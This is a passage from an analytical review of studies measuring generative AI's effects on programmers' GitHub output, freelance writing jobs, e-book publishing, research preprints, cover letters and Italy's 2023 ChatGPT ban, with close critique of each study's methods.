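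Nobody around the launch chose Python because Copilot would support it, so the comparison avoids self-selection, the worst problem with studying volunteers. But R is used mainly for statistics, and its users' activity may have changed that year for unrelated reasons. Programmers who know both languages could also have moved work from one to the other. If the two languages started with equal contributions and 5% of R's moved to Python, a gap of 10 percentage points would appear without any increase in the total.

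More contributions also mean more work for reviewers. *AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers by Increasing Maintenance Burden* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects after Copilot's introduction. Output rose, mostly because less experienced contributors produced more, but their code needed more rework. The experienced core programmers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own.

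That can be consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that maintainers coded more and managed less, because the two studies examined different changes. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the effect of giving a maintainer Copilot, while Xu and colleagues looked at the effect of letting contributors get it too. A maintainer could save an hour a week by using Copilot and lose two reviewing code that other people wrote with it. A study that followed only the contributors would count their extra output as uplift and leave out the maintainer's extra review time.

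### Countries with and without ChatGPT

Quispe and Grijalba's comparison of countries with and without legal access to ChatGPT, described earlier, has the widest coverage but the least control over other changes at the time. It uses synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the comparison countries so that their combined trend runs parallel to that of the countries with access. The method also gives more weight to the earlier quarters that best resembled the later ones in the comparison countries, then runs an ordinary difference-in-differences regression on the weighted data. Ordinary synthetic control requires the weighted comparison countries to match the level of the countries with access as well as their trend, which is difficult when some countries have many times more programmers per inhabitant than others.

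The weights can only be spread across comparison countries, which lacked access, and few of those were large. Russia was one of the large ones, but many of its programmers emigrated after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and their uploads no longer counted toward Russia's total. Unless the weights happen to give Russia little influence, this loss looks like a gain in the countries with access.

Uploads rose without a clear rise in the number of programmers or projects, so the same people may have been writing more code, or they may have been uploading the same amount in smaller pieces. GitHub studies of Italy's ban rely on a more precise date.

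### Matching adopters with the previous year

Demirer and colleagues have far more detail on individuals, with data on more than 100,000 GitHub users who started using one of three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete, which was all that Copilot offered in 2022, suggests the next few lines. Interactive agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, edit several files and run tests while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs remotely, work on a task unsupervised and then submit a pull request.

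The researchers dated each person's first use from Microsoft's internal records or from traces in public code. For example, Claude Code reads a settings file called CLAUDE.md, so a person's first commit of such a file is a reasonable sign that they have started using the tool. Programmers who used Claude Code only in private projects would not appear in the public data.

They then paired each adopter with someone who had never visibly adopted any of the tools. If a programmer started using Claude Code on 10 June 2025, her match had to have opened a pull request on 10 June 2024. Among the people who qualified, the researchers picked the one whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to hers. For tools whose adoption dates came from subscription records, they matched on the week instead of the day and required both people to have made a commit and opened a pull request in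 that week.

Using the previous year avoids a serious spillover problem. By 2025 many programmers with no visible trace of AI were using it, so comparing adopters with them would have hidden part of the effect. But the comparison with 2024 also attributes to the tool any other change between the two years that affected adopters. In addition, the matches had all been on GitHub since before 2020, while adopters could be newer and might still have been getting more active.

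The researchers divided each person's weekly output by their average before adoption, then subtracted the match's figure from the adopter's. They tracked this difference for 30 weeks in an event study. The table gives the average difference for weeks 21 to 30, when excitement about the new tool should have worn off. Docker, in the last column, is a non-AI program that packages software to run the same way on any computer.

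| Change in weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +22% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +12% |

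Demirer and colleagues add the figures for commits across the generations of tools to get cumulative gains of about 40%, 140% and 180%. For releases, the same addition gives 30%. No group of programmers in the data went through all three steps. The autocomplete figure comes from people who subscribed in 2022, and the agent figures come from people who started in 2025. If the gains compounded, the total for commits would be about 230%.

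The 34% figure for autonomous agents has no comparison group. An agent had written nothing before adoption, so the researchers divided its commits by the person's earlier output. This would exaggerate the gain if agents only took over commits that the person would have made anyway. But in that case the person's own commits should have fallen relative to the match's, and they rose.

### When people choose their own start date

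Suppose a programmer decides on Monday to build an app and installs an AI agent the same afternoon. Over the next few months she makes three times as many commits as before, but the new project alone would have doubled them. An event study would attribute the whole increase to the agent. Her steady commit rate before Monday would not reveal the error, because she took up the project and the agent at the same time.

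Adopters can differ from everyone else on the outcome being measured. Requiring each adopter's match to have been active on the same date helps a little, but opening a pull request on an ordinary day is a weaker sign of a busy autumn than installing a new tool. A cut-off like GitHub's avoids this problem because people's plans for the month don't determine which side of it they are on.

Demirer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker. They detect Docker adoption much as they detect Claude Code adoption, by the first appearance of a particular file. For both tools, activity jumped at adoption, but most of the increase faded within about five weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, GitHub Pro subscribers' commits were up 14%, which was not statistically significant, and Docker users' commits were up 23%.

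Docker may help people work faster, so some of the 23% could be a real effect. Demirer and colleagues treat the 23% as an upper limit on the bias and subtract it from the 109% for interactive agents, which leaves 86%. This check is useful, but 23% is not a true upper limit, because the bias could be larger for agents. People often add Docker when a project is nearly ready to run, whereas they may start using an AI agent when months of work lie ahead. On the other hand, some people who adopted Docker in 2025 were probably also using AI, which would inflate the placebo estimate.

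For agents, the gap is wide enough that a substantial part of the gain in commits is very likely real. The evidence for autocomplete is much weaker. Docker's estimated effects on files, pull requests and releases are larger than autocomplete's. The GitHub Pro estimate comes from fewer than 1,200 subscribers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7% to 36%, so the bias could be as large as the whole autocomplete effect on commits. A field experiment on autocomplete found a similar effect to the 36% estimated by Demirer and colleagues, which would be hard to trust without it.

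The paper's best evidence on agents comes from timing. It tracks people who adopted Claude Code in the first three weeks after its release. The effect on their commits settled over the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in late November. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. Someone who adopted an agent in March because of a new project would have no obvious reason to speed up the week a better model came out.

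### Whose output doubled

The 109% is an average of individual percentages, so a person who makes one commit a week counts as much as a person who makes 50. If the first goes from 1 to 3 and the second from 50 to 60, the average gain is 110%, but their combined output rises by 24%.

In the study, the gains were much larger for people who had done little beforehand. A separate calculation grouped users of interactive agents by their earlier output. Commits rose about thirteenfold above the old level in the least active tenth and by 12% in the most active tenth. For the tenth who had released the most software, releases changed by an estimated −0.7%, with a standard error of 2.1 points, so a gain above about 4% is unlikely. The output of the most productive programmers, who write a large part of the code, seems to have changed much less than the headline figure suggests. These results are for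 tools from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since.

### From code to released software

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of production in stages. At each stage, programmers combine what came from the stage below with further human work, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. If AI speeds up only the writing, unreviewed code piles up. The model calculates how much of a gain passes from one stage to the next:

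Gₛ = [θ(Gₛ₋₁)^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

G is output with the tool divided by output without it. The parameter θ measures how strongly a stage depends on material from the stage below. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily extra material can make up for a shortage of human work. When σ is close to zero, extra material does almost nothing to make up for that shortage.

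The researchers fitted the model to the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps only with writing lines. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ = −3. Autocomplete raised lines by 228%, so G starts at 3.28. The formula then gives (0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) = 1.54, or 54% more files, compared with a measured 51%. Applying the formula four more times predicts 9% more releases, compared with a measured 10%.

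With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if people did not change how they spent their time. In practice, they would write less code and review more, so the real limit is higher. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which is consistent with their also helping at later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer.

The model fits well, but the placebo, Docker, makes its explanation less convincing. Docker's estimated effect falls from 183% for lines to 12% for releases, much like autocomplete's fall from 228% to 10%, even though Docker does not generate code. Some of the pattern may therefore come from how the study measures output, since a few huge uploads can raise the average for lines but not for releases. The estimate of σ is especially fragile because it relies entirely on the autocomplete figures.

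The 109% figure for commits and the 20% figure for releases also describe different groups of people. A percentage change in releases can be calculated only for people who had published at least one before adopting an agent, which was true in about 14,000 of the 121,000 cases of adoption. Part of the gap between the figures could arise because people who publish releases may be established programmers with less to gain.

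The shrinkage is still believable for agents because the differences are so large. Agents write wordier code, which inflates counts of lines and files without adding anything useful, but that cannot explain why pull requests rose three times as much as releases. Results vary by product. Claude Code users made 29% more releases, while the estimated change in releases for Codex users was almost exactly zero, even though their own commits rose 94%.

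Counts of new apps and extensions are a rough check on whether the extra code reaches users. New iPhone apps numbered 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The number of new Android apps began to recover after years of decline. There was little change on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. None of these series has a comparison group, and the growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before agents were common.

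Total use did not grow with the number of apps. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and found that the totals were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. They conclude that most of the additional apps reach nobody, either because the apps are poor or because people have limited attention.

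That conclusion is a little too strong. If 40,000 apps a month became 80,000 while the failure rate rose from 79% to 86%, the number that found at least a small audience would still grow from 8,400 to 11,200. Three months is also a short time for people to discover an unknown app. The data do suggest that many more people can now finish and publish an app, but that these apps have so far not led people to use more new software in total.

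### The trouble with counting commits

Most of these studies rely on commits or uploads of commits, which were a tolerable measure when a person had to make each one. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports that monthly commits on the site grew from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion by August. GitHub did not give a reason, but Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* linked the growth to AI-written code. The number of programmers and how hard they work could not plausibly have changed enough to double the total in four months.

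Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* gives a later, higher figure of 7.4 billion commits a month, six times as many as a year earlier. The share of pull requests started by agents also rose, from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026).

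Even GitHub's own totals are hard to compare over time. Its annual review, *Octoverse* (2025), counted nearly 100 million commits in August 2025. If 7.4 billion is six times the figure of a year earlier, that earlier figure was about 1.2 billion, twelve times the review's count. The two series must measure different things, perhaps public projects in one and all projects in the other, so combining them in one graph would show an enormous jump that never happened.

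Tools also differ in how often they commit. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) notes that Replit's agent makes a commit every time the user types an instruction. Someone who needs 12 attempts to get a button in the right place therefore creates 12 commits instead of one. If uplift were measured by commits, the less capable agent would appear to give more of it.

Demirer and colleagues checked for a milder version of this problem. The number of lines per commit did not fall after adoption, so people were not just splitting the same work into smaller commits. But their data end in March 2026, before the count doubled. Agents that commit automatically have become much more common since then, so a repeat of the study could easily find a larger effect on commits with no change in what people finish.

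Difference-in-differences does not correct for automatic commits, because they inflate the counts of the people who gain access to an agent and not those of the comparison group. The inflation starts on the same day as the treatment, so it is included in the estimated effect. It would cancel out if both groups' counts were inflated by the same percentage.

Excluding the agents' commits does not solve the problem either, because many carry no label. *A Year of AI Disclosure in Critical Packages* (2026) examined software that many other programs depend on. The share of commits with a visible sign of AI rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, and nearly all of the increase came from people declaring that AI had helped them. The share naming an agent as the author peaked at 1.33% but ended at 0.41%, almost exactly where it started. Such a low share could mean that maintainers of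 critical software use agents much less than other people do, or that they commit the agents' work under their own names.

Future studies will need outcomes that an agent cannot produce by itself, such as changes an independent maintainer accepts into an established project, or software people still use a few months later. Both are rarer than commits and take longer to appear, so researchers will need more programmers and longer study periods to detect the same effect.

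## Writing: freelance work, books and research papers

Most writing, unlike a commit on GitHub, leaves no record of who wrote it and when. Researchers studying ChatGPT's effect on writers have therefore looked at places where people sell text or submit it for judgement, such as freelance sites, Amazon's bookshop and archives of research papers.

### Freelance jobs

Upwork is a large freelance site where clients post short remote jobs and freelancers apply for them. For *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) collected the work histories of about 79,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders, whom they counted as exposed to ChatGPT, with people in less affected occupations, such as administrative services, video editing and data entry (listed in their Brookings summary,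 *Is generative AI a job killer?*).

Relative to the comparison group, jobs per writer fell 2% and monthly earnings fell 5.2%. The chance that a writer started any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, a drop of about a tenth from its earlier level.

The 2% figure comes from a regression on the inverse hyperbolic sine of the job count, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but allows zeros. Most freelancers start no new job in a typical month, so most of the data are zeros, and the coefficient is not a percentage change in the number of jobs. Among freelancers who still had work, the number of jobs fell 4.7%. If 10% fewer writers find work and the rest find 4.7% fewer jobs, the total falls by about 14% (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86), or somewhat less if the writers who lost all their work had few jobs to begin with.

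The sample also includes only people with an active profile in April 2023. Writers who had already closed their accounts are missing, which probably makes the fall look smaller. Hui and colleagues found almost identical effects on designers and illustrators after the first popular image generators came out in 2022, so a slump that hit only writers that winter could not explain both results.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) measured demand more directly by counting jobs posted on a large freelance site between July 2021 and July 2023. They grouped the jobs by requested skills, then compared writing, software and engineering jobs, which they classed as exposed to AI, with data entry, audio and video jobs. In the eight months after ChatGPT's launch, posts for exposed jobs fell 21% relative to the comparison jobs. The fall was 30% for writing, 21% for software and 10%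 for engineering.

The averages in the paper are enough to work out the writing estimate by hand. They are logarithms of weekly posts per country.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.23 | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| Data entry | 2.08 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
| Audio | 0.63 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Video | 1.26 | 1.19 | −0.07 |

The three comparison groups changed by an average of −0.13, so the difference is −0.36, a fall of 30%. The fall would be 22% with data entry as the only comparison and 34% with video alone. Data entry is the most doubtful comparison, since a chatbot can tidy a list or fill in a table. The direction of the result is reliable, but its size depends heavily on which jobs ChatGPT is assumed not to have affected. The published standard error does not capture this uncertainty, because it relies on only four groups of jobs.

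Demirci and colleagues have better evidence that ChatGPT was the cause. Job posts fell most for the kinds of work that people most often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT".

Other studies find a similar pattern for narrower tasks. CSH's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* describes a study of over 3 million postings in which jobs writing "About Us" pages for websites fell by 50%. Translation jobs fell by 30% for Western languages and about 20% for others. Results for programmers are less consistent. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023) found that web developers on a freelance site gained work and earnings after ChatGPT's launch, while translators lost both. This could fit with the 21% fall in software posts if clients stopped posting small jobs and developers took on larger ones, but neither study tests that.

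### What lost jobs imply about AI writing

A client can switch from a freelancer to a chatbot even if the chatbot writes worse. Suppose a shop owner values a freelancer's product description at $80 and pays $60 for it, a net gain of $20. If a free chatbot produces a description worth only $40 to her, her net gain is $40, so she uses the chatbot and the freelancer loses the job.

Like the fall in forum questions, the fall in job posts measures substitution. It shows that many clients found AI text good enough for the price, not that the text matches a professional's or that professionals write faster with AI. The data also leave out people who would never have paid a writer but can now produce a decent brochure themselves with AI, and their uplift may be the largest.

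Hui and colleagues found that freelancers with strong records lost at least as much work as others. Chatbots may have come close to the quality that clients had paid a premium for, or weaker freelancers may have used AI to catch up. The second would be uplift, but the Upwork data do not record who used AI, so we cannot tell the two explanations apart.

The published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* also reports that the remaining jobs were more complex and better paid, and that more freelancers competed for each one. A researcher who looked only at pay per job could therefore conclude that ChatGPT had helped freelancers.

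### Three times as many books

Amazon lets anyone publish an electronic book at almost no cost, so a tool that makes writing easier should quickly increase the number of titles. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted about 100,000 new e-books a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. In some categories, such as travel, monthly releases grew more than fivefold.

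They also ran AI-detection software on over 50,000 randomly chosen titles. The share with detected AI text was roughly zero through 2022, 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025, according to a May 2026 revision quoted in Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026). The growth in releases therefore closely followed the growth in AI text.

Reimers and Waldfogel judged each book's quality mainly by how many people had rated it. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so they measured how quickly ratings accumulate at each age and projected every book's total to five years after publication. By this measure, average quality was stable until late 2022 and then fell, with larger drops in the categories where releases grew fastest.

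Average readership per book can fall even if no one writes a worse book. If 100 books have 10 readers each and 200 new ones have 1 reader each, the average drops from 10 to 4, but total readership rises from 1,000 to 1,200. The researchers therefore also compared books of the same rank. The 200th most-rated new book in a category and month attracted more ratings than the 200th did before ChatGPT, while the top 100 did about as well as before.

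NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) roughly estimates the benefit to readers. If quality had fallen as it did but the number of new books had stayed the same, readers' benefit from new books would have dropped by 13%. With the actual increase in releases, it rose by about 5%, and at the peak release rate, three times the old one, it would rise by about 10%. These figures come from a model of how people choose books, so they are less certain than the counts.

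The number of ratings a book receives reflects attention as much as quality. If readers buy the same number of books in total, tripling the supply will cut the average number of ratings by two thirds, even if every book is as good as before. Comparing fast-growing categories with slow-growing ones does not remove this problem, because crowding is worst where growth is fastest. Books with detected AI text also have lower star ratings, which suggests that some of the difference in quality is real.

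The latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), attributes most of the gap in readership between AI books and others to differences between their authors. It also finds that established authors released more books while their output without AI held steady, so their AI books seem to have added to their other work rather than replaced it. This is the closest the book data comes to measuring uplift in output, though authors with more ideas or more free time may also have been the ones who took up AI.

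### Whether AI books take readers from others

Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number and quality of books without AI text stayed stable. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They matched the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and similar fiction sold on Amazon to daily sales, and classed a book as substantially AI-written if software attributed more than 25% of its text to AI. Substantially AI-written books made up 20% of titles but 12.1% of sales. Their share of sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

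Some of the study's most striking figures are hard to interpret because its sample contains only books published since January 2023. The number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew 9-fold. But the first quarter includes only a handful of new releases, while later quarters also include many older books whose sales have faded, so revenue per title would have fallen even without AI.

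Comparing each book's sales up to 90 days after release avoids this problem. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, average revenue for books without AI text fell in seven of eight genres, but it rose 35% in fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared last and was least common. AI books taking sales from others would produce this pattern, but eight genres are too few to rule out a change in taste. Both studies may be right, since one mostly uses ratings across all kinds of books and the other uses revenue from popular fiction.

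Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 287 of 385 authors published more per month after their first substantially AI-written book. This is weak evidence of uplift because the study included only authors who went on to release another such book. It therefore left out anyone who tried AI once and gave up, and those authors could have lowered the result.

### Dating AI use from vocabulary

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). To compare authors before and after they started using AI, the researchers inferred each author's start date from the words in their abstracts, because no one had recorded it.

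The researchers first measured how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023. They then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts and measured the frequencies again. A later abstract scores high if its wording is closer to the rewritten versions than to the originals. They count an author as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract scores above a threshold.

A simplified case with one word shows why this produces false positives. Suppose that a word appears in 2% of AI-assisted abstracts and 0.1% of others, and that 10% of abstracts are AI-assisted. The probability that an abstract containing the word is AI-assisted is

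(0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.001) = 69%

so 31% of the abstracts flagged are false positives. If only 1% of abstracts were AI-assisted, as might have been true soon after ChatGPT's launch, the probability would be 17%. Real detectors combine many words and do much better, but false positives are still most common, as a share of all flags, when few people use the tool. Those are the months when a launch study most needs accurate dates.

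The errors also accumulate over a career. If each paper has a 5% chance of a false positive, an author who posts two papers has about a 10% chance of being wrongly labeled an AI adopter, and one who posts ten has about a 40% chance. The regression controls for lasting differences between authors, but not for temporary increases in their output. Someone who posts three times as many papers this year as last is about three times as likely to be falsely flagged, and the extra papers that follow will look like an effect of AI.

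Other errors bias the result in the opposite direction. Authors who heavily edit AI text may escape detection and end up in the comparison group, which raises that group's output if AI helps. Flagging a paper also counts every co-author as an AI user, even if only one used it. Detection can also fail for reasons unrelated to the author. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of book reviews, warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how people produced the text.

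Adopters posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar non-adopters. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not identified a causal effect, partly because authors choose when to adopt. Their estimates stayed positive when they changed the detection method and threshold, but changing the threshold does not address the possibility that authors may have adopted during productive spells.

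The differences between authors are more persuasive. On bioRxiv the increase was 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. A tool that makes English easier to write should help the first group more, while there is no obvious reason for productive spells to favour that group. However, *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 million abstracts and found that the change in scientific vocabulary in 2024 was strongest among authors working in non-native English contexts. Detectors may therefore be better at spotting these authors' AI use, or may more often mistake their use of newly fashionable words for AI use. The same uncertainty applies to studies that look for AI text in preprints from countries that block ChatGPT.

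Quality is harder to judge than quantity. Among papers without signs of AI, those in more complex prose were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among papers with signs of AI, they were less likely to. Authors with weak results may have relied on AI most, so this pattern doesn't show that AI made the research worse. But it does mean that complex prose has become a poor guide to which papers deserve an editor's time.

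The same study includes a natural experiment that does not depend on detecting AI text. In February 2023, Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine. Kusumegi and colleagues compared visitors who reached arXiv through Bing with those who came through Google, before and after that date. Bing's visitors began to open books 26% more often, and the papers they opened were slightly newer. The date is precise and Google's visitors are a suitable comparison group, but people who switched to Bing to try the chatbot may already have had different reading habits. The experiment also measured only what people read, so it cannot confirm the increase in what they wrote.

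### Cover letters that anyone can write

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com from 2021 to mid-2024. Each applicant names a price and writes a short cover letter. Before ChatGPT, a letter tailored to the job took effort, and applicants who made that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Tailored letters were therefore what economists call a signal, and employers had good reason to favour them even if they did not care about the prose.

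The researchers had a language model score each letter from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the applicant had read the job description and responded to its details. They then estimated how the score and the price affected an applicant's chance of getting the job. Dividing one effect by the other gives the value of a better letter in dollars:

value = standard deviation of scores × (effect of one point / effect of one dollar)

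Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by about $26. By spring 2024, this had fallen to about $15. Scores had also become more spread out, so one standard deviation covered more points, and the value of a single point fell by a larger proportion, from about $9 to about $3.

This comparison over time has no unaffected group, so other changes in the market could have contributed. But Freelancer.com's records make the explanation unusually convincing. In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI tool for writing letters, and Galdin and Silbert could see who used it. Letters that took longer to write scored higher if they were written without the tool but lower if they were written with it, so a high score was no longer a sign of effort.

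Suppose one applicant had the tool in 2022 while her rivals still wrote their own letters. If it improved her letter by one standard deviation, she would have gained an advantage worth $26 on every application. A randomised trial that gave the tool to a few applicants would have correctly measured a large uplift in their chance of being hired. But each job still goes to one person, so once every applicant has the tool, all the letters improve and nobody gains an advantage over the others.

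The site's totals fit this account. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, a factor of 2.17, while each application's success rate fell to 0.45 of its earlier level. Multiplying the two gives 0.98, so hires per job hardly changed.

A change in who gets hired may not show up in the average. Galdin and Silbert used data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which cover letters give employers no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed these shifts in the real market. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), another study of Freelancer.com, also found that letters had become less informative, but found no evidence of a change in overall hiring rates or wages. This is compatible with the simulation, which predicts only small changes in both.

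### Volume, quality and response

The studies count different things, and in each market some of them rose while others fell.

| Market | Rose | Fell | Not observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance work | Budgets and competition for remaining jobs | Job posts; writers' earnings | Speed and quality of writing |
| Books | New releases; number of modestly read titles | Average readership and star ratings | Time spent writing each book |
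| Research papers | Papers per adopter | Value of polished prose as a guide to quality | Actual date of first AI use |
| Cover letters | Tailoring; applications per job | Employers' response to a better letter | Use of outside chatbots |

The benefit of more writing depends on how many people are available to respond to it. Doubling the number of applications produced almost no additional hires, because employers had no more jobs to fill. Tripling the number of books would raise the estimated benefit to readers by about 10%, because a few of the new titles would suit someone better than anything already on sale. More research papers could bring anything from no benefit to a proportionate increase, since a sound result stays useful however many others appear, but only if somebody finds it.

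## Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban and other regional blocks

A regulator's order blocked ChatGPT throughout Italy for four weeks from the end of March 2023. Unlike adopting a coding agent, losing access was not the programmers' choice. Three analyses of GitHub activity have used those dates, and their headline results are a 50% fall in output, a 10% rise among newer users and a 6% fall.

### What the regulator ordered

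On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after discovering a flaw that had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal details. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that on 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Its main objection was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models. The next day, the Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to report on its compliance, with a possible fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales.

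The order applied to OpenAI and did not forbid anyone to use ChatGPT. OpenAI responded on Friday 31 March by blocking Italian IP addresses. Some studies date the ban from that day and others from 1 April, but the first full working day without the service was Monday 3 April. Access returned on Friday 28 April, after OpenAI added age checks and gave people a way to object to the use of their data for training.

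The ban is attractive as a natural experiment for two reasons. The Garante acted over privacy, so the timing had nothing to do with how productive Italian programmers were. The press also gave no warning, so people could not prepare by finishing work early or installing a VPN.

### Three analyses of the same ban

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky produced the first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the ban was still in force. They replaced it a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which uses a larger sample and reaches a different conclusion. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers all four weeks of the ban and the month after. All three analyses use difference-in-differences and count only public activity on GitHub.

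| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 draft | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | 36,374 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period before the ban | 27–28 March | 27–28 March | 4 February–31 March |
| Period during the ban | 3–4 April | 3–4 April | 1–28 April |
| Main outcome | Published a release that day | Produced any output that day | Weekly commits, pull requests and new repositories |
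| Overall result | No overall figure; −50% among users who listed an organisation | +5% | −6.4% |
| Newer users | Smaller fall than among older accounts | +10% | −15.2% |

Kreitmeir and Raschky also report results for a few more days, up to 11 April in the draft and 6 April in the later version.

### The 50% fall

The 2023 draft reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure covers only releases by people who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On a typical day, 2.4% of these people published a release, and the ban lowered that share by an estimated 1.2 percentage points.

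Few people account for this result. Of the 1,786 Italians in the sample, about 960 (54%) listed an organisation. A drop of 1.2 percentage points in that group is about 12 fewer people publishing a release each day, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from a fall of about a tenth to a fall of about nine tenths.

Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated the ban's effect on four outcomes, for people with and without an organisation, over two periods. Of these 16 estimates, only this one was significant at the 5% level. If the ban had done nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would have been 56%. A broader count of output also fell among people with an organisation, but by less than one standard error.

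The size of the fall is also hard to believe. For lost access alone to halve the average, at least half of these developers would have had to rely on a four-month-old chatbot so completely that they published nothing without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that people were busy finding ways around the block, but that would also have had to affect at least half of the developers.

The 2024 version repeats the estimate for releases on the same four days with more than four times as many users. The fall is now 0.17 percentage points (standard error 0.11). In the first sample, combining people with and without an organisation gives a fall of about 0.8 points, so the estimate shrank by nearly 80% when the sample grew. The new estimate has the same sign as the old one but is not significant at the 5% level, although Kreitmeir and Raschky describe it as confirmation. The 50% figure should no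 longer be cited as a finding.

### A rise among newer users

The main outcome in the 2024 version is whether a person did anything productive on a given day, such as uploading a commit or closing a reported issue. Among people who had opened their GitHub accounts in 2017 or later, the probability rose by 2.4 percentage points relative to the comparison countries, an increase of about 10% on the average of 23.6%. The estimate for people with older accounts was almost exactly zero.

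Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been holding newer programmers back. Its early answers to programming questions were often wrong, and in one test people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. An experienced programmer may spot a faulty answer at once, while a beginner may build on it and lose time. This explanation is plausible and would mean that ChatGPT gave beginners negative uplift.

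However, the numbers in the paper's appendix suggest that most of the estimated increase in Italy reflects a decrease elsewhere. Activity among newer users in Austria, France and Spain fell by 1.85 points between the two pairs of days. Adding the estimated effect of 2.37 points gives a rise of only about 0.5 points in Italy. Over four days instead of two, activity among newer users fell by 2.2 points in the comparison countries and by about 0.4 points in Italy.

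That result would still be valid if parallel trends held, but Easter makes this assumption doubtful. Easter fell on 9 April in 2023, so the first four working days of the ban were the Monday to Thursday of Holy Week. Schools in Austria and most of Spain were closed all week, and the Thursday was a public holiday in most of Spain. Italian schools generally closed only on the Thursday. Parents, students and teachers in the comparison countries therefore had more reason to be away from their computers than Italians did.

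Kreitmeir and Raschky tested for a holiday effect by running the same comparison for Holy Week in 2022, seven months before ChatGPT existed. Newer users in Italy became 1.6 points more active that year relative to the comparison countries, compared with 1.9 points for the ban in the same kind of regression. The 2022 estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points, so it is not statistically significant, and Kreitmeir and Raschky treat the test as passed. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the holiday accounts for the whole effect, and taken at face value, it suggests that the holiday accounts for most of it.

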